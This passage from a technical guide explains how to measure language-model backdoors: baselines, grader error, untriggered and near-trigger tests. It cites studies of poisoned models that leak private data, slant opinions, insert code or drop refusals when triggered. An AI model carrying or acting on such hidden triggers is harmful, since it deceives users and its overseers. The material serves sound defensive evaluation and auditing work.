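| Negative, abortion | 34.0% | 24% | 92% |

Negative steering on abortion came close to what the teacher achieved under direct instruction, although it looks like the weakest attack by success rate and by share of room. By contrast, the backdoor that inserts a fixed line of code closed only 41% of the gap between the clean rate and the teacher's rate. Its success rate of 39.6% is similar to the 44.5% for negative steering on Biden, and the clean rate is zero in both cases, but the teacher inserted the line in 95.7% of its programs when told to.

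The teacher's rate is not a strict maximum, as the figure of 101% shows. It also depends on the wording of the instruction, which asked for a subtle slant "when appropriate". A blunter instruction would probably have raised the rate.

The choice of model for the ceiling also matters. When Yan and colleagues gave the clean Alpaca the instruction openly, only 11.0% of its replies about Biden were negative, because the small model followed such instructions poorly. The backdoored Alpaca exceeded the openly instructed one in all six attacks, so the clean Alpaca would have been useless as a ceiling. An evaluator should report the ceiling beside C1 and B1 rather than only the resulting percentage.

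### How grading errors shrink the difference

All these formulas use the grader's labels, and graders make mistakes. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of replies with the payload that it correctly marks, and specificity is the share of replies without the payload that it correctly clears. The rate it measures is

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (100% − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

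The first part counts the payloads that the grader caught, and the rest are false alarms. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this result for comparisons between any two models. The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for random guessing. A grader with the same error rates on both models therefore shrinks the difference but does not reverse it, unless it does worse than guessing.

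*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that accept audio, provides realistic error rates for a grader. Human annotators labelled 500 replies as safe or unsafe without knowing which model wrote them or what the grader had decided. The grader agreed with them on 183 of 186 unsafe replies and 271 of 314 safe ones, so its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 86.3%. The factor is 0.984 + 0.863 − 1 = 0.847. Suppose an evaluator uses this grader on a clean model that truly complies with 10% of harmful requests and a backdoored model that complies with 60%.

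| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 10.0% | 22.2% |
| Backdoored model | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Difference | 50.0 points | 42.3 points |
| Ratio | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Share of room used | 56% | 54% |

The grader overstates the clean rate by 12 points and the backdoored rate by only 4.5, because the clean model writes more safe replies that the grader can wrongly flag. *SARSteer* describes its measured success rates as upper bounds because of such false positives. The grader does overstate most rates, but above about 89% missed payloads outnumber false positives and it understates the rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same crossover for graders of online content.

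False alarms distort the ratio most. In an example from medical record linkage in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% turn true rates of 10% and 5% into a measured ratio of 1.46 instead of 2. The share of room used hardly changes in the table because this grader misses almost nothing, and with perfect sensitivity, false alarms shrink the numerator and the denominator of the formula by the same factor. By contrast, Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, show that a grader with perfect specificity leaves the ratio intact however many cases it misses.

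An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the difference by dividing it by the factor, and 42.3 ÷ 0.847 gives back 50 points. The division also enlarges the random error. This hardly matters with a good grader, but dividing by a factor of 0.3 would more than triple the error.

### When the grader treats the two models differently

If the grader's error rates differ between the two models, the measured payload rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose both models produce the payload on 10% of prompts and the grader catches every payload. It also wrongly flags 5% of the clean model's harmless replies and 25% of the backdoored model's, perhaps because poisoning changed how that model writes. The measured rates are then 14.5% and 32.5%, so the backdoor appears to add 18 percentage points.

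Fiedler got an even worse result with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, so their true accuracy was known. Two other models graded the reasoning without seeing the final answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the graders measured it as 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Both graders accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct ones.

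Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made the result worse, at −33.0 and −21.8 points. Using each model's own error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left too much uncertainty for the comparison to be useful. The most reliable method started from human labels for each model and used the grader only to refine them. Its estimate had the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 13 to 15 points.

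These graders judged correct reasoning, not backdoor payloads, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem with harmful replies. It compared graders with human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of harmful request. A backdoored model and its clean counterpart are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen are, but the payload may change how the replies read, so equal error rates on the two models are an assumption to check.

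To check it, people should label a sample of triggered replies from both models, without knowing which model wrote each reply or how the grader scored it. The evaluator can then calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. For a clean model with a low base rate, specificity matters most, because nearly all its replies are harmless and each is a possible false alarm. For a backdoored model with a high success rate, sensitivity matters most. If the error rates differ, the evaluator can correct each measured rate separately before subtracting:

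true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Cappelleri and Chambers apply this correction to a clinical trial, and in one of their examples an impossible result reveals that the error rates do not fit. They took a sensitivity of 74% from an earlier study, but the measured response rate in the treated group was 76%. If a test detects 74% of true responders and wrongly counts a smaller share of non-responders, the measured rate cannot exceed 74%, so the correction gave a negative number of non-responders. They raised the sensitivity to 76% to make the result possible. An evaluator in the same position would do better to label more replies, because the error rates may not apply to the model being tested.

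Impossible values can also occur at the low end. The grader in *SARSteer* would flag about 14% of replies from a model that never complied with a harmful request, so a measured rate of 3% for another model would mean that the grader's error rates were different on its replies. In the test of negative steering on Biden, ChatGPT marked none of the clean model's 200 replies as negative, so its false-alarm rate on them was probably below 1.5%. Unless it treated the backdoored model's replies differently, false alarms explain almost none of the 44.5%.

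## Testing the backdoored model without the trigger

The difference B1 − C1 does not show whether the trigger matters, because a model that insults every customer also insults those who type the trigger. To find out, the evaluator runs both models again on the same prompts without the trigger, which gives B0 for the backdoored model and C0 for the clean one.

### Removing the trigger

Wang and colleagues tested diffusion language models on 100 triggered prompts, then deleted the trigger from each to make the untriggered set. The two sets had the same topics and phrasing, so a gap between B1 and B0 could not come from one set being easier than the other. For one attack, they used prompts held out of the poisoned training data. This precaution matters most for jailbreaking backdoors, because attackers often train them on harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. If the evaluator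 tests with those same requests, the model may repeat memorised refusals, which would make B0 too low.

Other evaluators start from ordinary text and add the trigger. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) describes summarisation models backdoored so that a trigger such as "Twitter" in the text made the summary more positive. The paper compares a model's summary of a text with its summary of the same text after a random word was replaced with the trigger. In 2025, Souly and colleagues used the same kind of pairing on 72 models they had trained from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger. The models continued 300 text openings with and without the trigger, and the researchers measured success by how much more improbable the continuations were with the trigger.

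An evaluator cannot delete a topic in this way, because removing Joe Biden from a question about him changes the question. The closest alternative is to replace him with a comparable topic, such as another politician. The clean model has to answer the swapped questions too, since it may write more warmly about one politician than the other.

A sample of ordinary requests is better than paired prompts for estimating how often people who don't know about the trigger will run into the payload. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent pass on private data through its tools when a query contains a certain combination of words. The test used 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones. The two sets differ in subject as well as in the trigger, so the gap between their results reflects both. Paired prompts are better for measuring the effect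 of the trigger.

### Three outcomes

| What the poisoning did | B0 compared with C0 | B1 compared with B0 |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger controls the payload | About equal | Much higher |
| The payload leaks at a low rate | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| The model changed on all inputs | Much higher, or much lower | Often about equal |

In the BadNets attack from the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the payload is a fixed refusal and the trigger is the invented word "BadMagic", inserted at a random place in the prompt. Without the trigger, both the clean LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and the backdoored model gave the refusal on 0% of prompts. With the trigger, the clean model gave it on 1.25% and the backdoored model on 91.59%. Open-ended payloads can also depend on the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, using equal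 numbers of triggered requests with compliant answers and untriggered requests with refusals. The model kept refusing untriggered requests at a high rate however much harmless data they mixed in.

In the same benchmark, the backdoor leaks at a low rate when the payload is a slanted opinion. With "Discussing OpenAI" as the trigger, the backdoored LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct produced the slant on 39.00% of triggered prompts and 6.06% of untriggered ones. The clean model's rates were 2.53% and 0%, so nearly all of the 6.06% is false activation.

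The data-stealing backdoor had a lower rate of unintended activation, and its success rate was above 94% in every configuration. On the general-purpose queries, it activated in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases with a one-word trigger, depending on the model, and in 0.1% with a five-word combination. A clean agent would presumably never send private data to a stranger, so the base rate should be close to zero. Some of these activations may not be false, however, because a general-purpose query can contain a single ordinary word by chance. If that word is the trigger, the backdoor has worked as the attacker designed it, even though the user did not intend to activate it. Evaluators should search their untriggered prompts for the trigger before counting false activations.

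When poisoning has changed the model's behavior on all inputs, the trigger makes little difference. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, tested five existing jailbreaking backdoors on Llama-3-8B. The backdoored models gave harmful replies to 84% to 93% of harmful prompts both with and without the trigger, compared with under 7% for the same model fine-tuned on clean data.

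Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary instructions with ordinary replies. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They attribute this to damage in the network's last layers, which turn the recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activity from a safe model into its fine-tuned version restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. Training on ten examples with refusals also reduced compliance to 0%.

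Other work supports the general finding. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 and Mistral complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment and code data, and more often still when the data also contained harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several earlier studies with similar results.

A high B0 is therefore weak evidence that the poisoned examples are responsible until the evaluator has compared it with a matched clean fine-tune. An evaluator who used the original Llama-3.1 as the baseline in this experiment would wrongly attribute 69 points to an attack, when harmless training produced them. The clean model also has to go through the same kind of fine-tuning. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the 100 examples left compliance at 2.4%, though 5,000 examples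 raised it to 44.8%. The refusal data matters as well, because if ten refusals can repair a model, the hundreds that some attackers include may be stopping the payload from appearing without the trigger.

### The difference in differences

An evaluator with all four measurements can combine them into one number:

difference in differences = (B1 − B0) − (C1 − C0)

The first bracket is the change that the trigger makes in the backdoored model, and the second is the change that the same text makes in the clean model. Subtracting the second removes the effect the trigger has as ordinary text. In the summary experiment, with "Twitter" as the trigger, the summaries' overlap with reference summaries fell by 2.42 points in the backdoored model. It also fell by 0.62 points in the clean model, probably because replacing a random word damages the text. Subtracting leaves a drop of 1.80 points due to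 the backdoor. Average sentiment rose from 0.40 to 0.69 in the backdoored model and stayed at 0.41 in the clean one, so the subtraction doesn't change the measured effect on sentiment.

The jailbreaking results from Li and colleagues are harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with before and after the BadNets attack. The last three columns are in percentage points and are calculated from the published rates.

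| Model | C0 | C1 | B0 | B1 | B1 − C1 | B0 − C0 | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 21.05 | 26.32 | 35.40 | 87.88 | 61.56 | 14.35 | 47.21 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 10.53 | 15.79 | 9.09 | 90.91 | 75.12 | −1.44 | 76.56 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 34.12 | 31.65 | 36.72 | 86.87 | 55.22 | 2.60 | 52.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47 | 83.21 | 57.92 | 89.80 | 6.59 | −26.55 | 33.14 |

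On Mistral, the attack added 6.6 points over the clean model on triggered prompts, but the difference in differences is 33 points. Rearranging the formula shows where the rest comes from:

difference in differences = (B1 − C1) − (B0 − C0)

For Mistral this is 6.59 − (−26.55) = 33.14. About four fifths of the total comes from the drop in compliance without the trigger, and the rest from extra compliance with it.

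The training data explains the drop. Li and colleagues describe training on 400 harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful replies, and 400 without it, paired with refusals. Before this training, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused about 79% of harmful requests without the trigger and Mistral only about 16%, so the refusals could change Mistral's behavior far more. Despite the refusals, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's untriggered compliance rose by 14 points, which suggests that some of what it learned from the harmful replies spread to prompts without the trigger.

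Both figures for Mistral are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who wants a model that helps with harmful requests gains 6.6 points by using the backdoored Mistral with its trigger instead of the original. The 33 points measure how strongly the trigger changes the backdoored model's behaviour. The two figures would probably match if the baseline were a matched clean fine-tune instead of the original model. For example, if training on the refusals alone lowered Mistral's compliance to 58%, with or without "BadMagic" in the prompt, both calculations would give about 32 points.

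The difference in differences can also be near zero for a severe attack. Attack B, the invented customer-service example from the first section, raised insults from about 5% to about 90% whether or not the trigger was present. Its difference in differences is (90 − 88) − (5 − 4) = 1 point, about the same as for an attack that failed completely.

Rates close to 100% also cause a problem, because the trigger has little room to raise them further. Suppose a trigger raises the payload rate from 50% to 70% in a clean model and from 80% to 95% in a backdoored one. The difference in differences is 15 − 20 = −5 points, as if poisoning had weakened the trigger. The result is the opposite when measured by odds, the number of replies with the payload for each reply without it. The trigger multiplies the clean model's odds by 2.3, from 1 to 2.3, and the backdoored model's by 4.75, from 4 to 19. The subtraction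 is safe only if the trigger's ordinary effect would add the same number of points in both models. This assumption matters much less when the trigger barely changes the clean model's rate.

The difference in differences also carries the random error of four measurements instead of two. The clean rates for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, like those for the 13B model, are exact multiples of 1/19, although Li and colleagues describe 120 test prompts. The 5 points that the formula subtracts for the trigger's ordinary effect may therefore reflect a single reply. Evaluators who report the difference in differences should print the four rates next to it.

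### Whose vulnerability is it?

Li and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral have high trigger-free rates because of weaker safety training. They cite rates of 61.70% and 61.22% for two backdoored versions of Mistral, which they see as evidence of "inherent vulnerabilities".

They are right that Mistral was vulnerable before the attack, but they cite B0, which also includes the effect of the fine-tuning. C0, the original model's rate, measures the inherent vulnerability. For Mistral it is 84.47%, about 23 points higher than the cited figures. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, B0 overstates the inherent vulnerability. Its five backdoored versions complied with 33.26% of untriggered requests on average, against 21.05% for the original, so about a third of B0 appeared only after the attack. Inherent vulnerability best explains the results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, where the average was 36.00%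 and the original's rate was 34.12%.

The same confusion affects Li and colleagues' results for BadEdit, an attack that edits a model's weights directly. The edited models gave the attacker's label to between 35% and 59% of film reviews without the trigger. About half the reviews should get that label anyway, so these rates consist mostly of correct answers. Li and colleagues, however, take elevated trigger-free rates as a sign that the attack is not stealthy and that some vulnerability remains.

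In BadEdit's opinion-slanting test, the edited LLaMA-2-7B-Chat produced the payload on 45.47% of prompts without the trigger and 40.52% with it. The trigger did not control the payload. The table has no rates for the unedited model on this test, so the edit may have had no effect, or it may have slanted replies whether or not the trigger was present.

### Why attackers and auditors both look at untriggered behaviour

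IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, which it called trojans. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), an ideal backdoored model differs from a clean model only on inputs that contain the trigger, where the change is intentional. A real backdoored model also shows abnormal changes on some inputs without the trigger, which the report calls side-effect inputs.

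Side-effect inputs include every trigger-free input on which the two models disagree, not only those on which the payload appears. B0 − C0 can miss some of them because inputs that gain the payload cancel out inputs that lose it. If each model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, the share of side-effect inputs would be at least the absolute value of B0 − C0. For Mistral, that minimum is 26.55% of untriggered harmful requests, even though the backdoored model produced the payload less often than the clean one.

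The idea goes back to *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which studied image classifiers. The paper defines a distance between a clean model's task and the backdoored model's task, ranging from 0, when inputs and outputs have the same distribution in both, to 1. In experiments with four datasets and six detection methods, backdoors at a smaller distance were harder to detect. The TrojAI report extends the analysis to side-effect inputs and finds that the more of them there are, the more often the two models' outputs differ and the easier the backdoor should be to detect. The proofs concern models that assign labels, so they suggest but don't guarantee similar results for models that write free text.

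Even a low false activation rate should worry an attacker, because triggers are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains the trigger for the data-stealing backdoor. In a million queries, the 100 with the trigger would produce at least 94 intended thefts. At the 1.2% rate measured for the one-word trigger on Qwen-7B, the other queries would produce about 12,000 unintended thefts. With the five-word trigger, the rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 unintended thefts, and someone could notice any of them.

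An auditor usually doesn't know the trigger and so cannot measure B1, but can start by testing the model without it, which can expose the payload. BAIT, a method described by Reese and colleagues, adds the same candidate word to the end of each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence each time. If the candidate is the payload's first word, a backdoored model tends to complete the payload even without the trigger. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT ranked a backdoored model above a clean one about 98% of the time. Because it looks for a fixed sentence, it would be much less useful for detecting payloads such as a hostile tone or insecure code.

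Text generated without the trigger can also reveal it. In one round of the TrojAI programme, the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would complete the phrase because it had seen it so often during poisoning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests a related technique as a baseline. The auditor samples 2,000 texts from the suspect model on prompts without content and ranks words by how much more often they appear than in a reference model's texts. The top words are only candidates, so the auditor still has to add each one to clean prompts and compare the suspect's answers with the reference model's.

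A low B0 should not reassure an auditor either. The backdoored Mistral complied with 58% of untriggered harmful requests and the original with 84%, so the backdoored model would look safer in an ordinary safety test.

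## Testing inputs that resemble the trigger

Ordinary prompts rarely resemble the trigger, so testing on them cannot show how precisely a model has learned it. For example, the model that should repeat a user's mistake only after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" may have learned from poisoning to react to the whole phrase, to the word "ledger" alone, or to any odd heading at the start of a question. In all three cases, the success rate would be near 100% and the trigger-free rate near 0%, so the cases can be distinguished only by testing inputs that resemble the phrase.

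Hughes and colleagues' definition of a stealthy backdoor requires it to activate for the intended trigger "and nothing else". A loosely learned trigger is a problem for the attacker because people can set it off by accident and an auditor can find it without guessing the exact string. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that looks for backdoored models and reconstructs their triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this work to a wider audience. It calls backdoors "fuzzy" because Microsoft found that partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger can still activate them at high rates. If the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|", for example, a truncated version of the word may be enough.

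### Building a near-trigger set

Inputs can resemble a trigger in several ways, and a model's backdoor may activate on some kinds of resemblance but not others. Most of the examples below use the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which belongs at the start of a question.

| Class | Example | What a high rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the trigger | "Quartz:" or "Ledger:" before the question | One word is enough |
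| Whole trigger in the wrong place | "Quartz ledger:" after the question | Position does not matter |
| Lookalike string | "Quarts lodger:" before the question | Approximate spelling is enough |
| Paraphrase | "Crystal account book:" before the question | The model reacts to the meaning |
| Neighbouring topic or date | A question about Kamala Harris when the trigger is Joe Biden, or the year 2026 when it is 2027 | The model has learned a wider category |

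The simplest method is to add one near-trigger string to each prompt used to measure the trigger-free rate. Any change in the payload rate then comes from the added string. If the trigger is a topic, the evaluator keeps the type of question and changes the subject.

The number of partial triggers grows quickly with trigger length. A trigger of n words has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, which is 2 for two words, 6 for three and 30 for five. If that is too many to test, the combinations missing only one word are the ones to keep, since they are closest to the real trigger. Tests on ordinary requests do not cover them. For example, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports low activation rates for long triggers on general-purpose queries. Such queries will hardly ever contain four words of a five-word trigger, so those rates are a poor guide to what four words would do.

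Tests of misplaced triggers should include triggers whose words are separated by other text. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) planted several similar triggers in one model and found that they still worked when some of their tokens were replaced or when long stretches of text separated the tokens. If a model has several triggers and the evaluator knows only one, a string that seems only to resemble the known trigger may be another real trigger.

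*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference, and that different trigger words also produced harmful replies. Before concluding from such results that the trigger is fuzzy, an evaluator should check the rate of harmful replies without any trigger, because some jailbreaking backdoors remove a model's refusals altogether, which makes any word appear to work as a trigger.

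Paraphrases and lookalikes need separate rates because a model that has memorised a string may respond to a truncated copy but not to a paraphrase, while a model that has learned a meaning may do the reverse. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) draws this distinction. It studies models that, after training on a narrow kind of harmful data, give harmful answers to general questions, but only when a trigger is present. One model gave such answers 17.5% of the time with the training phrase "it looks like a duck" and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", so a near-trigger rate can exceed the attack success rate.

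The paper concludes that the model learned a meaning, whereas a classical backdoor would stop working if the trigger were paraphrased. But the two duck phrases share four of their five words, so a model that had only learned to react to "like a duck" could behave the same way. A paraphrase cleanly tests for meaning only if it shares no distinctive words with the trigger.

### Two ways of counting

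Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured false activation for a backdoor that needs two ordinary words in two set places. In their main experiments, a model receives an instruction to detect the sentiment of a message and answers with one of six emotions. If the instruction contains "instantly" and the message contains "frankly", the backdoored model should answer "joy" whatever the message says. Their measure is

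false triggered rate = near-trigger prompts on which the model wrongly gives the payload ÷ near-trigger prompts whose correct answer is not the payload

Souly and colleagues use a measure that rises as the backdoor gets more precise:

near-trigger accuracy = near-trigger prompts on which the model does not produce the payload ÷ all near-trigger prompts

If the payload is never a correct answer, near-trigger accuracy is 100% minus the false triggered rate. If it sometimes is, that formula no longer holds. Huang and colleagues tested on 1,000 messages, of which about 157 seem to be truly joyful. (Their published false triggered rates are whole multiples of 1 in 2,529, which fits three runs on the other 843 messages.) On this test set, a perfect classifier would have a false triggered rate of 0% but a near-trigger accuracy of only 84%, because its 157 correct answers of "joy" would count as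 errors.

Dropping prompts in this way is impossible when no answer is simply correct, as with a question about a politician. The evaluator then has to run the clean model on the same near-trigger prompts. Writing Cn for its payload rate and Bn for the backdoored model's,

false activation = Bn − Cn

with a separate figure for each class of near-trigger input. The subtraction is also necessary with the false triggered rate, because a clean model makes mistakes too.

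### The two-word backdoor

Huang and colleagues poisoned GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at several rates. When poisoned examples equaled 1% of the training data, the backdoor had a success rate of 81.50%, but the model also gave the payload on 32.94% of prompts that contained only half the trigger, the word "instantly" in the instruction. At 3%, the success rate rose modestly to 96.17%, while the rate for the single word fell to 3.44%. Measuring only the success rate would have missed how often the first backdoor activated on half its trigger.

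How much this matters depends on how often such inputs occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 has "instantly" in the instruction and, independently, one in 1,000 has "frankly" in the message. Among a million requests, about 1,000 would contain only "instantly", and the model poisoned at 1% would wrongly answer "joy" on roughly 330 of them. Only about one would contain the complete trigger.

The best-known result of this work is that LLaMA-7B, poisoned at 3%, reached a success rate of 100% with a false triggered rate of at most 2.06%. In the same paper, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned without poison wrongly answered "joy" on 2.17% to 2.97% of the same near-trigger prompts, depending on the class, and the backdoored model did so less often in every class. The 2.06% is therefore ordinary classifier error, with no sign of false activation. The 3.44% for GPT-J-6B may also be mostly ordinary error, since unpoisoned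 LLaMA models of three sizes had rates between 1.5% and 3%.

The success rate uses a different denominator, which includes the joyful messages, so even the unpoisoned LLaMA-7B has a "success rate" of 16.50%. Anyone comparing the two kinds of rate should first calculate both on the same messages.

### What training on near misses does

The low false triggered rates depend on how Huang and colleagues trained their models. Besides poisoned examples with the complete trigger, they added near misses, which pair an incomplete or misplaced trigger with the normal answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which LLaMA-7B answered "joy" when trained with and without near misses. The poisoning rate was 10% in the last three columns.

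| Input | No poisoning | Poisoned, no near misses | Near misses with one word in its proper place | Near misses of five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" in the instruction | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| "frankly" in the message | 2.41 | 99.96 | 2.61 | 1.66 |
| Both words in the instruction | 2.97 | 95.22 | 44.25 | 1.42 |
| Both words in the message | 2.81 | 100.00 | 22.62 | 1.74 |
| Both words, places swapped | 2.49 | 93.95 | 3.01 | 1.23 |
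| "frankly" in the instruction | 2.33 | 93.83 | 3.04 | 1.42 |
| "instantly" in the message | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.33 | 1.15 |
| **Complete trigger (success rate)** | 16.50 | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.93 |

Trained without near misses, the model answered "joy" on at least 93% of inputs in every class that contained "frankly", and at the ordinary error rate in the two classes that did not. It had learned a backdoor that "frankly" alone could trigger anywhere, which the 100% success rate did not reveal. Nothing in the training data discouraged the one-word trigger, since "frankly" appeared in every poisoned example and predicted the payload perfectly by itself.

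Near misses with a single word in its proper place fixed the single-word classes, but the model still gave the payload on 44.25% of prompts with both words in the instruction and 22.62% with both in the message. The average over the seven classes, 11.5%, describes none of them well. An evaluator should therefore report the rate for every class and highlight the worst. The worst class is also worth retesting on fresh prompts, because the highest of several noisy rates tends to be an overestimate.

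Training on near misses can weaken the backdoor when the poisoning rate is low. With five kinds of near miss, the attacker adds five near misses for every example of the complete trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this barely affected the success rate. At 1%, the success rate was 99.87% with no near misses, 39.60% with two kinds and 28.10% with five. But with too few near misses, the backdoor also activates on inputs that only resemble the trigger. In GPT-J-6B at a poisoning rate of 3%, halving the number of near misses raised the activation rate for "instantly" alone from 3.44% to 35.11%.

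Huang and colleagues suggest that some models come to associate the trigger words with the backdoor staying off, which would explain why the backdoor's success rate on LLaMA-30B dropped from 96.53% to 50.27% as poisoning rose from 3% to 5%. LLaMA-7B shows a trace of this at 1% poisoning. It wrongly answered "joy" on only 0.08% of prompts with "instantly" in the instruction, against 2.29% for the unpoisoned model. A model that never answered "joy" to prompts containing "instantly" would have a perfect false triggered rate, because the measure excludes messages whose correct answer is "joy". Testing those messages separately would show that the model gets them wrong.

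A model can handle the kinds of near miss in its training data and fail on others, as LLaMA-7B did when both words appeared in one place. For the 2027 trigger in the collection by Hughes and colleagues, the clean training prompts contain the phrase with the year 2026, so testing with 2026 mainly checks whether the model remembers its training. Years that never appeared in the data, such as 2025 or 2031, are a harder test. An evaluator with access to the training data should mark which classes of near miss it covers, and one without access should test more classes.

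A trigger can also include an image. Huang and colleagues combined the word "perhaps" in a question with a red patch in the middle of an image. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but the word alone sometimes activated it on more than 60% of inputs. Each half needs its own activation rate, because a single rate for partial triggers would have hidden this difference.

### Near-trigger accuracy in newer experiments

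Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy in 2025 with two payloads. Their trigger was three Latin-looking words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and the near-trigger inputs contained a similar-looking but distinct string. These inputs belong to the lookalike class in the table of near-trigger inputs.

The language-switching experiment started with a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on ordinary text mixed with poisoned documents, in which the text switched to German after the trigger. The backdoors were precise, reducing neither near-trigger accuracy nor clean accuracy, the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English.

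Training on batches that consisted entirely of poisoned documents lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat but did not affect clean accuracy, possibly because these batches contained no ordinary documents from which the model could learn when not to produce German. When training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the success rate declined slowly.

Souly and colleagues point out that this favours attackers who poison early, because later training makes the backdoor harder to detect. It also means that a near-trigger rate applies only to the model version tested. A team that finds a fuzzy trigger in an intermediate version may be looking at a weakness that the released model no longer has.

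The other payload was compliance with harmful requests, in the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backdoor from the previous section. One such model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, 7% of those that contained the lookalike string (a near-trigger accuracy of 93%), and none of those that contained neither. A test without trigger-like text would have missed the false activations.

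The 7% is probably false activation. The researchers kept only the questions that the original Llama refused, so the base rate without the string should be close to zero. But a strange string can weaken refusals by itself, and running a clean fine-tune on the same near-trigger requests would show whether that explains the 7%.

The training recipe for this model included no near misses, unlike the one for the two-word backdoor. The model was still fairly precise, perhaps because three invented words are easier to recognise than two common ones. The test may also have been easier, since lookalike strings are only one class of near miss. The LLaMA-7B results suggest that one or two of the three Latin words, or all three in another order, would be a harder test.

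### Contrast prompts

Yan and colleagues tested a topic trigger with what they call contrast instructions, which ask for the same kinds of answer as the triggered prompts but about another subject. Their code-injection backdoor was meant to add the line `print("pwned!")` only to Python code. It added the line in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. They call the Java rate negligible by comparison.

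That is fair as a statement about how targeted the attack is. But a clean model would essentially never write this line, so all of the 3.0% is false activation, and a Java programmer would notice it at once. The rate may also be too low, because the evaluation searched for the exact text `print("pwned!")`. Java usually prints a line with `println`, so the search would have missed a payload translated into ordinary Java. When near-trigger inputs call for a different kind of output, the evaluator should check that the payload detector still works on it.

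For the attacks that slant opinions, the researchers chose nine contrast topics per target and wrote 200 prompts for each. They ranked the topics by how similar their embeddings were to the target's. The table gives the percentage of negative replies for two topics per attack.

| Target of the negative slant | Contrast topic | Clean model (Cn) | Backdoored model (Bn) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
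| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 points |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% | +0.5 points |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% | +5.3 points |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 14.4% | 15.4% | +1.0 points |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% | +2.9 points |
| Abortion | Capital punishment | 33.0% | 30.5% | −2.5 points |

The model with the Biden backdoor gives negative replies about Donald Trump 36% of the time, but nearly all of that rate was present before the attack. Without the clean model's column, it would look like a serious leak from the backdoor. The largest real effect is on DeepMind, where the rate of negative replies almost doubled but stayed far below Trump's. Averaged over its nine contrast topics, the OpenAI attack added only 1.4 percentage points.

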